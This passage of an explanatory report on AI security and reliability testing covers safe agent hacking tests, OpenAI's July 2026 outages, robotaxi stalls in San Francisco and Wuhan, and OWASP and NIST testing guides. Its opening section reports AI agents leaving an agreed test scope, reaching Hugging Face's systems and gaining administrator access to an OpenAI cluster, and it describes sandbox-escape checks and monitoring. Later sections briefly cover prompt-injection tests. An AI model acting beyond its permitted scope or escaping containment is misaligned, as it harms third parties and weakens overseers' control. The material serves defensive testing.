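80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court could count violations quite differently, but a fine anywhere near this size would matter much less than Bonta's other demands, which are that OpenAI be ordered to change how it works and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. The European Commission also reportedly plans to investigate both OpenAI and Anthropic.

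### How to run such a test safely

The first rule of security testing is to get permission from the owner of every system involved. This rule relies on the testers deciding what to attack. An AI agent can leave the agreed scope without anyone deciding that it should, so technical limits have to enforce the scope as well.

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow certain rules. Hacking tests should run in a sandbox with no internet access, connected only to the service that runs the model, and someone should verify this before every evaluation. The harmless program that checks an agent product's sandbox is a good start here too. But these agents are good at finding flaws, so Anthropic also wants the model to try to escape first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and to stop and report if it succeeds.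 OpenAI's case shows why one successful check isn't enough, and OpenAI now plans to attack its own isolation continually with automated tests.

The targets should be copies made for the test. Some domain names are reserved for testing and can never belong to a real website, so using them would prevent a mix-up over names like the one in Anthropic's case. The instructions should also state which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic recommends telling an agent that it should not use the internet, rather than that it has no access. If an agent is told it has no access but does, it may take a real website for part of the exercise. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution.

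**Credentials.** Anthropic wants the keys for the model service kept outside the sandbox, where the agent can't read them. Any credential the agent does need should expire when the test ends, as a scanner's login should. OpenAI's agents eventually gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters, so testers should also try the agent's credentials on internal systems.

**Monitoring and stopping.** A monitor needs the test's scope and has to follow the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, because reviewing records afterwards can't prevent a break-in. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At Hugging Face the agents took 17,600 actions in about two and a half days, an average of nearly 150 every half hour, so an automatic stop is much safer. People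 should then decide whether the test may restart, but only after they know what went wrong, a step OpenAI missed in early July.

Testers can rehearse this, preferably on a weekend, by running a script that tries to contact a forbidden address. The run should stop automatically, and someone with the authority to decide whether to restart it should answer the alert.

If a test reaches someone else's system, its owner needs to know at once which accounts, data and credentials the agent touched. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face fairly quickly, the day after its own alert, but by then Hugging Face had spent a week investigating an intruder it couldn't identify. Testers need a complete record of outgoing connections, stored where the agent can't change it, and a named person responsible for contacting the owner.

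## OpenAI's outages of July 2026: losing an AI service and testing for it

On 19 July 2026, some ChatGPT users couldn't load or continue conversations for 57 minutes, and some requests to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, failed. OpenAI began stopping its hacking tests the same day because of a security alert. OpenAI (2026) attributes the outage to maintenance on its cloud servers and mentions neither the tests nor an intruder. The outage was one of several that month. An ordinary fault like this can stop a company's AI work as completely as an attack can.

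### How the loss of one database copy spread

The maintenance made one copy of the database supporting an internal identity service unavailable in one region. The region's remaining capacity couldn't handle the full load, so requests slowed down or failed. Caches then became less effective, which put more load on other services.

OpenAI's automatic failover, which moves work to a spare system when the main one fails, moved too little traffic out of the region. Protective controls began to reject requests to prevent a worse overload. At about 7:46 Pacific time, 38 minutes after the trouble began, engineers started redirecting traffic to other regions by hand. Everything was working again by 8:05.

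Two-thirds of the outage had therefore passed before the manual redirection began. If automatic failover had made the same redirection within 5 minutes and recovery had still taken 19, the outage would have lasted about 24 minutes.

OpenAI doesn't say how many copies of the database it had or how busy they were. Suppose three copies share the work and each runs at 80% of its capacity. If one disappears, the other two have to run at 120%, which they can't do. If each had been running at 60%, the remaining two would rise to 90% and could handle the load. To survive the loss of one copy, each of the three has to stay below two-thirds of its capacity even at the busiest hour. A monitoring page can therefore show three healthy copies at 80% when losing any one would overload the other two.

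Programs that repeat failed requests can make an overload worse. If a program repeats each failed request twice, an overloaded service can receive three times its usual traffic. In an outage on 20 April, a temporary fault hit an authentication service with too little spare capacity, and OpenAI found that retries, caching and routing amplified the overload.

### Failed logins, blocked websites and a repair that came undone

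Two days after the July database failure, some people couldn't log in to ChatGPT, Codex or OpenAI's developer platform. An infrastructure supplier had performed unintended maintenance on a login database and then restarted it twice, the second time automatically. OpenAI says that users already logged in could continue, and that the models kept answering requests from other companies' software. A monitor that sent the model a question every minute from a logged-in account would have detected no problem.

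On 18 November 2025, a network supplier's faulty configuration blocked OpenAI's websites for just over three hours. OpenAI (2025) reports that the mobile apps and the API kept working. An employee who knew this could have switched to her phone. The insurer's assistant reaches the model through the API, so it would probably have kept running.

The longest of the July outages began on 23 July. A supplier's maintenance system extended routine work to the wrong network devices and removed routes that carried traffic in and out of a region. As the network recovered, the supplier's automatic protection against overload attacks dropped legitimate traffic and caused a second wave of errors, according to OpenAI. On 25 July, engineers removed a configuration that was incompatible with a running service, but a flaw in the release system let an automatic process put it back, so OpenAI had to repair the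 same fault twice in one night.

| Date | Minutes | What went wrong | Test that would probably have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | 190 | A supplier's configuration blocked the websites | Cut off that supplier on a replica and look for another way in |
| 19 July 2026 | 57 | The remaining database capacity was too small | Turn off one copy at peak load |
| 21 July 2026 | 32 | Database restarts stopped new logins | Restart the database while test users log in |
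| 23 July 2026 | 402 | A region lost its network, then attack protection dropped traffic | Cut off a region, then restore all its traffic at once |
| 25 July 2026 | 85 | A faulty configuration came back after its removal | Undo a change, then run the next automatic release |

OpenAI doesn't blame the model for any of these outages. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers incidents at Microsoft, found that infrastructure was the main cause of failures in language model services. But some faults are particular to AI. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into four groups, and two of the groups are faults in a model's configuration and faults in the engine that runs it.

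Smaller disruptions are common. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counts about 166 incidents on OpenAI's status page in roughly nine months. Schenck's *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT service disruption. Here's what's happening* (2026) reports a later one, when ChatGPT's performance degraded on 1 December.

Other AI companies have outages too. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* cites an analysis by the network-testing company Ookla, which counted days on which users reported at least ten times as many problems as usual. Across four AI apps, such days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. These figures measure complaints rather than downtime, so growth in the number of users may explain part of the rise.

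### What an availability figure means

Thirty days have 43,200 minutes. If a service is down for 57 of them, its availability is

1 − 57 ÷ 43,200 ≈ 0.9987, or 99.87%.

This calculation treats the outage of 19 July as total, although it affected only some users. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, explain that operators such as OpenAI count each minute of a partial outage as 0.3 of a minute. By that method, the 57 minutes count as about 17 and availability rises to 99.96%, but anyone who couldn't open ChatGPT at all still lost access for the full 57 minutes.

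The discount reduced ChatGPT's outage total between February 2023 and August 2024 from 5,185 minutes to 2,744. The four July outages in the table add up to 576 minutes. Availability for the month would be 98.7% if they were counted in full, and 99.6% if OpenAI counted them all as partial.

In early September, OpenAI's status page listed ChatGPT's availability over the previous 90 days as 99.64%. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* converts this to just under eight hours without service. If the page still discounted partial outages and every outage was partial, the disruption could have lasted up to 26 hours. The API's availability was higher, at 99.94%, so a company needs the figure for the service it uses.

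It also has to include its own software. Suppose the insurer's assistant needs a login system, application code, a document store, a model and a mail tool, and each works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all five are working about 99.5% of the time (0.999^5). The assistant is down for about 216 minutes a month, even though each part is down for only about 43.

These averages don't show when the outages occur. OpenAI's 57 minutes fell on a Sunday morning in California, while the outage of 23 July lasted most of an American working day.

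### How much a second provider helps

A company can pay for a second AI service and use it when the first fails. If each has an availability of 99.5% and they fail independently, the chance that both are down at a given moment is

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, or 0.0025%.

That is about one minute in 30 days, compared with 216 for one service. But both may rely on the same cloud region or network supplier, and the company may reach both through the same gateway, such as LiteLLM. In the next table, each service still has 0.5% downtime, but some of it comes from a shared cause:

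| Downtime from the shared cause | Both services down, per 30 days |
|---|---|
| None | about 1 minute |
| 0.1% | about 44 minutes |
| 0.4% | about 173 minutes |

In the last row, paying for a second service saves only 43 of the original 216 minutes.

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT and several Claude models had problems at the same time for 78 minutes, and Grok, xAI's chatbot, also had an incident that day. Based on the availability figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published, outages at two independent services would overlap for only about three minutes in 90 days on average. The longer overlap makes a shared cause plausible but doesn't prove one, because single outages often last an hour, so a rare coincidence can easily last that long too. Chu and colleagues also found weekly and monthly patterns in both companies' failures, so outages could coincide more often than chance would suggest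 even without a shared supplier.

Some news coverage blamed a problem in a Microsoft data centre region in the eastern United States. Notebookcheck found no entry for one in Microsoft's public outage history, and Politis' *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Hit by Widespread Disruptions* reports no confirmed common cause. A buyer can ask both providers which cloud regions and network suppliers they depend on, but may not get a complete answer. Notebookcheck suggests keeping a smaller model on the buyer's own hardware as a fallback. It would give worse answers but wouldn't depend on either provider.

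### What users and businesses lose

Some of the best evidence comes from the stock market. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) compared American share trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. They used eight outages, all in 2023 and lasting from 18 minutes to four hours (Chong, *Generative AI and the stock market*). Trading volume was about 10% below average. The drop did not come until about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT for research rather than to place trades. It was larger for companies that had just published news. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) finds a 5.6% drop in trading by private investors.

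Some of the missing trades may have been bad ones, so less trading isn't necessarily a loss. But Cheng and colleagues also found smaller short-run price movements during the outages, which is consistent with well-informed investors trading less.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied individual work by asking ten heavy users of language models in South Korea to go without them for four working days and write a diary entry whenever they wanted to use one. Participants postponed tasks or gave them up, accepted rougher writing, and underestimated how long work would take. One adjusted her schedule or worked overtime. But participants also understood their work better and sometimes got more useful help from a colleague.

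Only ten people took part, six of them students. They had also volunteered, so the study may understate the disruption from a real outage, which can happen during a busy week. One participant said she wouldn't have taken part if she had had a programming assignment that week.

Older evidence from programmers is less dramatic. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 let researchers compare Italian developers with those in other countries, and *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that the ban's effects varied with developers' experience. *Beyond Code* (2025), which summarises research on the ban, reports no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of output, and some improvement among less experienced developers. But the number of closed issues (reported problems or tasks marked as finished) fell. A developer who loses a coding agent halfway through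 a task today may have to work out which files it has already changed, whereas losing ChatGPT in 2023 mostly meant losing a source of advice.

Institutions often have little to offer their users in an outage. On 23 July, the University of Colorado Boulder's *Service Restored* (2026) told people to wait a few minutes and try again. If the notice uses local time, it appeared about three hours after the trouble started. None of these sources estimates the cost of an hour without an AI service, which would vary greatly. Questions to an assistant about parental leave can usually wait a few hours, but an outage in software that vehicles depend on can leave them blocking a street.

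### Deliberate overload

In November 2023, OpenAI attributed a series of ChatGPT outages to abnormal traffic that looked like a denial-of-service attack from many machines at once.

AI services can also be overloaded in a subtler way, because some requests need far more computing power than others. Researchers showed that specially chosen inputs, which they called sponge examples, could make language models use much more energy and time than ordinary inputs. Agents may increase this difference, since one request can lead to a long series of model replies and tool calls.

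Suppose a typical answer has 300 tokens, but one request produces 30,000. If computation is proportional to the length of the answer, that request takes as much as 100 ordinary ones. An attacker who stays within a limit of 60 requests a minute could then still put the load of 6,000 ordinary requests on the system each minute. Owners therefore also need limits on output length, running time and the number of tool calls. Each user should have a separate allowance, or one person could use up the capacity meant for everyone.

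Defences against overload can cause outages, as happened on 23 July. In September 2025, wrongly configured protection rules stopped part of ChatGPT's web page from loading. OpenAI estimates that up to 20% of page loads failed to display answers during that incident. Tests of these defences should therefore check that they both block excess traffic and let ordinary users through.

### Load tests and removing a part on purpose

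A load test sends a system more and more traffic to find out when it slows down or fails. The insurer's testers can replace the model with a simple program that returns prepared answers at a realistic speed, because flooding the model provider with requests could harm other customers and may break the provider's rules. They then raise traffic to, say, twice the level of the busiest hour and record how many requests fail and how long the rest take.

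They should also make the replacement program slow. If two requests arrive each second and each takes 10 seconds, about 20 are in progress at any time. If the model slows down and each takes 60 seconds, the number rises to 120, although nobody is sending more requests. An application that can handle only 50 at once will then stop accepting new ones. A test that only switches the model off would miss this, because requests that fail immediately don't accumulate.

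Next, testers remove parts while the load is high. They might turn off one database copy, restart the login database or block a supplier's network. After its July outages, OpenAI plans tests like these, including checks that services can withstand the loss of a database copy. Before removing each part, the team writes down what it expects, such as "logged-in users notice nothing and new logins work within a minute". It then checks the prediction with both kinds of user. Starting on a replica of the system is safest, but a replica rarely has the same traffic or suppliers, so a careful team later repeats the test on the real system at a quiet hour, with a quick way to undo it.

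The test should also include bringing the part back, which can show failures that removing it can't. After an outage, users return all at once, log in again and repeat failed requests, and the system may fail a second time.

### Failover drills and a day without AI

In a failover drill, the insurer blocks access to its main AI provider and moves the assistant to the spare one. The team measures how long this takes and checks whether the spare provider accepts the full volume of requests and whether the same system prompt and tools still give usable answers. An API key for the spare provider that nobody has used for months may have expired or have a low spending limit. The team also has to practise moving back to the main provider.

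The spare model needs the same security tests as the main one. If it follows hidden instructions more often than the main model, an attacker who can force a switch to the spare gets an easier target. The spare's provider may also store prompts that the main provider doesn't. Testers can repeat the prompt injection and permission tests while the spare is running, and confirm that the application doesn't turn off safety checks to keep working.

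Agents need a separate drill, in which a tester cuts the connection halfway through a task. Suppose the connection drops after an agent has emailed the leave form to the manager but before it has recorded doing so. When the agent restarts, it may send the form again. A duplicate form is harmless, but the same mistake with a payment would be expensive, so the tester checks that the agent either performs each action exactly once or stops and asks.

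Finally, a department can work without the service for an ordinary day, exempting any task whose interruption could harm a customer. Staff keep a short diary, as participants in the Korean study did, noting which tasks stopped, which took longer and which they did just as well by other means. The delayed drop in share trading suggests that half an hour would be too short. Even a full day won't reveal everything, because some tasks come up only at month-end. But it will show whether anyone still knows how to do the work by hand, and whether the instructions are stored in a system that the outage also makes unavailable.

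### When the repair causes the outage

Efforts to improve security can also cause outages. On 17 November 2026, an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified communication failed. The NSA attributed the failure to "scheduled routine maintenance" and said its critical capabilities remained fully operational. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked it to patches for PHP, a programming language that many websites use. After the patches, some systems did not restart as expected. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources giving the same explanation.

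The disruption to the NSA's internal network lasted three days, according to Matishak's *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (2026). Recovery was difficult partly because logging in strained the network more than anything else did. The agency therefore staggered its employees' arrival times, according to Matishak's *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026).

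AI may have contributed indirectly. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, which led to urgent calls for updates. But Matishak, reporting on the second day of the outage, wrote that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw. Officials also said there was no sign that the NSA's trouble was an attack or was connected to that month's failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple.

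But companies are under pressure to patch quickly. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that AI tools find flaws so fast that the company has to release fixes at once instead of testing them as carefully as before. Companies used to install fixes on weekend nights, but now often do it in the middle of the week, when a mistake affects more people. Microsoft's outage that month is a less clear example of haste, because the company traced it partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer.

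Waiting to patch isn't safe either, since attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it repairs. A reasonable compromise is to patch one copy of a system first, restart it, log in as a new user and run a few ordinary tasks before patching the rest. This can take less than an hour. It also helps to restart that copy once before the patch, because a machine that has run for years may fail to restart for unrelated reasons. The team then practises returning to the old version and checks that the next automatic update doesn't undo the return, as one did at OpenAI on 25 July.

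## Stalled robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan

Robotaxis are cars that AI drives without anyone at the wheel. On 20 December 2025, some of them blocked streets in San Francisco, and on 31 March 2026, at least 100 stopped in traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhan. There is no evidence that either event was a hack, but they matter to security testers because a successful attack on a robotaxi service could also leave cars blocking the road.

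### A power cut and a backlog of questions

The trouble in San Francisco began with a fire at an electrical substation. About 130,000 customers lost power, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. The outage affected nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had 829 robotaxis in the area at some point that day.

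A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the staff advise the car but don't drive it. The car waits until one of them answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes the check as a precaution from the company's early days that had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind.

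In a filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) says requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm and that it suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. It reports no notable problems in the first hours of the outage. But The Voice of San Francisco quotes Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency director, as saying her department had trouble with the cars "almost immediately".

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. Several accounts report this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, which can't be right if only 829 were there. The count also includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, and in more than 96% of the stops the car drove on by itself. But the count doesn't distinguish a two-minute stop from an hour-long one, and Waymo declined to tell a city hearing in March how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

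San Francisco's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three stalled cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation. Carroll's staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. People had to go out and move at least 63 cars, and police or firefighters moved at least two of those.

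### How quickly a queue grows

Waymo hasn't published the number of requests, but invented figures can show how such a backlog develops. Suppose 60 requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer 40. The queue grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour it contains

30 × (60 − 40) = 600 requests.

If the staff answer in order of arrival, a car that asks for help at that point waits 600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes.

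| Minutes since the overload began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| 15 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 30 | 600 | 15 minutes |

The queue also remains for a while after requests drop. If they drop to 20 a minute after half an hour, the staff need another 30 minutes to catch up, compared with only 5 more minutes if the drop comes after 5.

A real queue would eventually level off, because a waiting car doesn't reach any new signals, but many cars could be stopped by then. With 829 cars and one request per car, a queue of 600 would mean nearly three-quarters of them were standing still.

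KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. That can be enough on a normal day, when few cars need help at the same time, but in a blackout hundreds need help at once for the same reason.

The order in which staff answer the cars' requests for help also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Helping a blocked car first is no use, because it can't move until the car in front does. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suspects that the industry's systems for prioritizing these requests are weak, and that this can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone.

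### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo has mostly tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports testimony by the company's product director, Chinmay Jain, that cars notified of such an outage don't need to send requests about dark signals at all. A sudden rise in these requests now sets off an alert. Waymo also says it has given its hotline staff more training and started sorting problems by priority.

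These repairs are sensible for this failure, but critics worry mainly about the next one. Axios notes that the December outage also affected mobile phone networks, and that in an earthquake hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency crews. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, wants companies to prove that their cars would cope with an earthquake. At the March hearing, the fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect its software to their notices of areas to avoid, but its representative wouldn't commit to that.

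Waymo told the regulator that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that the current rulemaking needed to address. That is hard to accept after a 40-minute ambulance delay. The company also says its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. This is a strong argument for having the cars on the road, but crash figures don't include cars that block ambulances.

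Events in July supported the critics. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in traffic after a fireworks show, and that some ran out of power and had to be towed. The crowd was the main problem this time, so a fix for dark traffic signals couldn't have helped much. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the manual overrides for public safety staff had reportedly not worked as designed. He wants proof that robotaxi systems can handle large incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

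### Wuhan: a hundred cars at once

The cars in Wuhan belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Next Web (2026) reports that they stopped in place instead of pulling over, some in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Gioino (2026), in *“萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放*, reports that some cars stopped on elevated roads and some passengers waited as long as two hours.

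Police said all passengers got out safely and nobody was injured. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary that 凤凰网 published 100 days later, says there were several rear-end collisions. Both accounts can be true if the collisions were minor.

Some passengers reached help much more easily than others. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats the account of a passenger whose screen showed a wait of about five minutes for staff. After ten minutes he pressed the emergency button. Someone answered within seconds and told him he could leave, and the door opened normally. Another passenger's emergency calls were repeatedly cut off, and it took more than 20 calls to customer service to reach anyone, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Even if the door opens, getting out on an elevated road with moving traffic is dangerous.

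City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* quotes a customer service employee who knew of no widespread fault and could only look up one car at a time. Staff who can see only one car at a time may treat a citywide failure as many separate complaints.

In a statement carried by Firstpost on 1 April, the police gave "system failure" as a preliminary finding and said the investigation was continuing. A city transport official promised the next day that the results would be public, but no official finding seems to have followed. FintecDaily wrote in September that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

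According to the 凤凰网 commentary, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered an automatic stop. That would explain why so many cars stopped together, and it is consistent with customer service telling one passenger there was a network fault. But the commentary gives no evidence, and a faulty software update could also stop a hundred cars at once.

Bloomberg's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported on 29 April that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles. Baidu and other companies couldn't add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Three national agencies also told local governments to carry out their own safety reviews. Officials were issuing permits again by 24 July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

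Apollo Go took no passengers in Wuhan for about four months. In August, people could hail its cars again in three districts. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reports that in November the company was still running road tests to prepare to gradually resume commercial service.

### Why stopping isn't always safe

Switching off a chatbot that has gone wrong is usually safe, but whether it is safe to switch off a self-driving car depends on where the car stops. A driver approaching at 80 km/h needs roughly 70 metres to stop on a dry road, so a car standing just past a bend is a serious danger. A car stopped at an intersection may be in little danger, but it can delay a fire engine.

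Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the stable state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Smith has argued for four years that the definition needs a minimum standard. On the usual scale of driving automation, a level 4 car has to reach such a state without human help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that level 3 may be the better label for regulators to use if a car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't.

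But moving out of the way can do more harm than stopping in the road. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over. A rule that a car must always clear the road would have required it to pull over.

The right response therefore depends on what has failed. A car that has lost only its connection still has working sensors and brakes, so it should normally drive to the nearest place out of traffic. If it can't detect what is around it, stopping in the lane with its hazard lights on may be the best option. China's mandatory safety standard for automated driving takes effect on 1 July 2027 (People's Daily Online, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). According to 凤凰网, the draft submitted for approval in June required the car's own system to keep control when communication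 is unstable or remote help fails.

### Tests for losing the service

Testers can start on a closed track by cutting one car's data connection in different places, such as a middle lane, a bridge and an intersection where the traffic lights are out. They record where the car ends up and how long it blocks the road. A person in the back seat should still be able to open the door and reach someone by phone, preferably over a different network. The testers then restore the connection and check that the car doesn't follow outdated instructions.

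A separate test is needed for when remote staff don't answer in time. In San Francisco, many cars could still send requests, but the answers came late. A car designed to pull over when its connection drops might wait indefinitely in that situation, because its connection still works. To test this, the remote staff leave a request unanswered for 15 minutes. After a set time, perhaps one minute, the car should choose something it can do safely without an answer.

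Neither test would have revealed a backlog, which appears only when many cars need help at once. Testers can simulate the whole fleet on a map of the city, turn off a third of the simulated traffic lights and send the resulting help requests to the real remote staff as an exercise. The longest wait matters more than the average, because a single car can block a fire station. The team also measures how long someone takes to suspend the service, which Waymo did about 55 minutes after requests rose sharply.

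The simulation should also remove things the recovery plan relies on. Waymo's own facilities lost power in December, so a plan to send every car back to the depot might fail in a blackout. Testers can then change what makes the cars stall, using a crowd or a damaged road instead of dark traffic lights, to see whether a fix works only for the previous kind of emergency.

To test emergency access, firefighters who have never handled the car try to move it, first with help from the hotline and then without. They should also try with a nearly empty battery, given what happened in July. Testers should call the hotline during the simulated overload, because a quick answer at a quiet time is weak evidence of how quickly it would answer in an overload. Since 1 July 2026, California law has required a person to answer within 30 seconds. Finally, the fire department closes a street, and the testers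 check that no car enters it and that cars already inside leave.

### What a deliberate shutdown would add

A fault happens at a random time, but an attacker could choose rush hour or wait for a fire or a flood. An attacker could also stop the cars again after the first recovery and might disable the hotline.

Recovery from an attack would also take longer. After an ordinary fault, the operator can send new instructions as soon as the system works again, but after an attack it first has to find out whether the instructions reaching its cars are its own. Until then, crews may have to move the cars one at a time. If all 829 cars in the San Francisco outage area had needed to be moved this way, 20 crews, each taking 30 minutes per car, would have needed about 21 hours.

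Being able to send instructions to a whole fleet is useful in a blackout, but it also makes the control system more valuable to an intruder. Testers can use a replica of the system to check that one employee's account can't stop every car without a second person's approval, and that a car doesn't obey a remote order to stop on a railway crossing. The operator and the city's emergency services should also practise clearing the main roads as if the control system can't be trusted.

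## What testing guides and laws require

Most of the tests described so far are voluntary. OWASP and NIST publish free guides that explain in some detail what to check. The EU's AI Act requires some of this testing but gives much less detail on how to do it.

### OWASP's 32 tests

The OWASP testing advice in the earlier sections comes from the AI Exchange, a broad guide to threats and defences. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* is a separate project that describes individual tests. Srivastava explains in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* that OWASP released version 1.0 in November 2025 because an ordinary penetration test of a website may not show whether someone can trick an agent into unauthorised actions.

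The guide's published files contain 32 tests in four groups:

| Part of the system | Tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Indirect prompt injection, limits on an agent's behaviour |
| Model | 7 | Poisoned training sets, evasion attacks |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Supply chain tampering, resource exhaustion |
| Data | 5 | Exposure of training data, data leaving the system during use |

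About ten of the 32 tests have little to do with security and cover matters such as bias, invented facts and whether users rely on the system too much. A supplier that says it "followed the OWASP guide" may therefore have run no injection tests, so a buyer should ask for the code and result of each test. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, its label for work at an early stage.

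### One test, step by step

According to skills.cat, a third-party site, each entry in the guide gives an objective, steps to follow, signs of a weakness and a remedy. The site's count of 44 tests doesn't match the guide's own files. AITG-APP-04, for example, is a test for input leakage, in which something one person types reaches someone who shouldn't see it.

At the insurance company, testers could run the test on a replica with two employee accounts. They use the first account to ask the assistant about sick pay and mention an invented claim number that appears nowhere else. They then use the second account to repeat the sick pay question word for word, rephrase it, and ask directly about recent claims. They also search everything the second account can open, such as shared summaries and exported chats.

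The system passes if the number never appears anywhere the second employee can see it. A single appearance in any number of attempts is a failure, because the number can only have come from the first conversation. Practical DevSecOps, a training company, likewise treats planted tokens in a model's output as definitive proof that training data leaked.

A test that finds no leak is harder to interpret. If 200 questions produce no leak, the calculation used for failed attacks puts the upper bound on the leak rate at about 1.5%, but this assumes the questions are independent, and they may not be. Suppose the application saves answers to common questions without keeping each user's answers separate. It then leaks whenever the second employee uses the same words while the saved answer still exists, and never otherwise, so 200 differently worded questions would miss the leak. Varying the conditions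 is better, for example by asking immediately, an hour later and under heavy load.

If the number does leak this way, the developers store saved answers separately for each user, and the testers repeat the steps that failed.

A pass is harder to define for prompt injection because some attacks will probably succeed against any model. The owner should decide before the test how many attempts the attackers get and what success rate is acceptable. An owner who sets that rate after seeing the result will be tempted to choose one that the system meets.

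### A checklist of 191 requirements

The Testing Guide describes what testers do, while OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* lists 191 requirements that a secure system should meet, in 12 chapters. Level 1 requirements apply to every AI system, level 2 to systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 to critical infrastructure and other likely targets. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most systems in production, which would include the insurer's assistant.

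An assessor must be able to check each requirement objectively, through testing, inspection or audit. Requirement C9.4.3, for example, is to "verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule". An assessor could compare the schedule with records of when the credentials changed.

The requirement's wording, though, would let a company comply by changing an agent's credential once a year, which is far too slow because thieves often try a leaked key within minutes. It also doesn't mention cancelling the old credential, the step that went wrong at Trivy and Cline. A good assessor would also test whether the old credential still works. OWASP's accompanying wiki suggests audit steps for every requirement, so assessors don't have to rely on the wording alone.

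The standard deliberately leaves out general application security, which OWASP covers in the ASVS, its older standard for web applications. A company that used only the AI standard could easily miss a flaw like the SQL injection in McKinsey's Lilli.

### NIST's drafts, and why to search for "SI"

An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". In documents that use the new terms, an "SI system" can be an ordinary chatbot. Agencies haven't changed documents they had already issued, so older drafts still use "AI", and anyone looking for recent US guidance has to search for both names.

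NIST's main project on the subject adapts its general Cybersecurity Framework, which companies already use to organise their security work. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) ranks each of the framework's 106 desired outcomes from 1 (high priority) to 3 (foundational), with separate rankings for securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attackers who use AI.

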